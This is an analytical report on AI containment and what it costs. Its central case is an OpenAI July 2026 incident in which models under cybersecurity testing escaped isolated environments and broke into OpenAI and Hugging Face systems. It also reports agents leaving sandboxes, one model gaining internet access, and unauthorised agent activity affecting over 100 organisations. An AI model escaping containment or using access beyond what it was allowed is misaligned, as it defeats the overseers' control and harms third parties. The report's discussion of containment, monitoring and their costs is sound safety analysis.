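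Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage has grown as the company gives Claude more access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. If the chance of failure falls by a factor of 10 while the possible damage grows by a factor of 20, the expected loss doubles. A better model therefore still needs outside controls if its owner responds to the improvement by giving it more access.

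### Will capable models defeat any enclosure?

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who had GPT-5.6-Cyber try to escape a virtual machine. It succeeded so often that the tester no longer considers an off-the-shelf virtual machine enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more software to attack.

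The position paper responds that the July escape showed flaws in one implementation and did not prove that containment is impossible. It also argues that written rules have advantages over training because people can read them, check the software that enforces them against a specification, and tighten them without undoing earlier protection. For example, if an administrator removes one action from the permitted list, everything already forbidden stays forbidden.

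That advantage lasts only while the enforcement works, which is the point in dispute. The researchers concede that a large, general-purpose service is hard to secure, so their reply to the objection is strongest for small monitors and enclosures with few features.

OpenAI's later tests support both sides. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company told teams of agents to try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, left their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. A sandbox that an agent can eventually escape may still be useful if it delays the agent long enough for someone to notice.

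### What the July failure cost OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that higher security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the incident, the company stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

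OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, for two weeks, on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the largest run was still on hold. The company had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and described the engineering effort as substantial.

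These updates give no total in dollars. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimates the cost of the investigation alone. OpenAI had used 3 million hours of GPU time, partly to have AI agents search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini considers $7 million a reasonable guess. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its research budget, in which case the investigation delayed research instead of adding to spending.

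Some of the expense will continue. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates this adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff also have to respond to the most serious alerts, and should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The July incident caused only some of these costs. OpenAI also slowed down because its upcoming Astra model showed signs of reaching the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI would probably have needed some of the new protection for Astra even without the incident.

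Despite the August measures, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked. The Straits Times reported that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Other organisations had to deal with the consequences too. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. The amount he requested doesn't show what the break-in cost his company. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, which may add legal costs.

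All of this resulted from a failed control, and Karliner notes in SC Media that nobody knows what preventing the incident would have cost. The monitoring estimate covers the cost of one protective measure, but OpenAI has not published the cost of the stronger isolation it added. Building the same protection earlier might have been cheaper, because OpenAI could have done the work without stopping research already under way.
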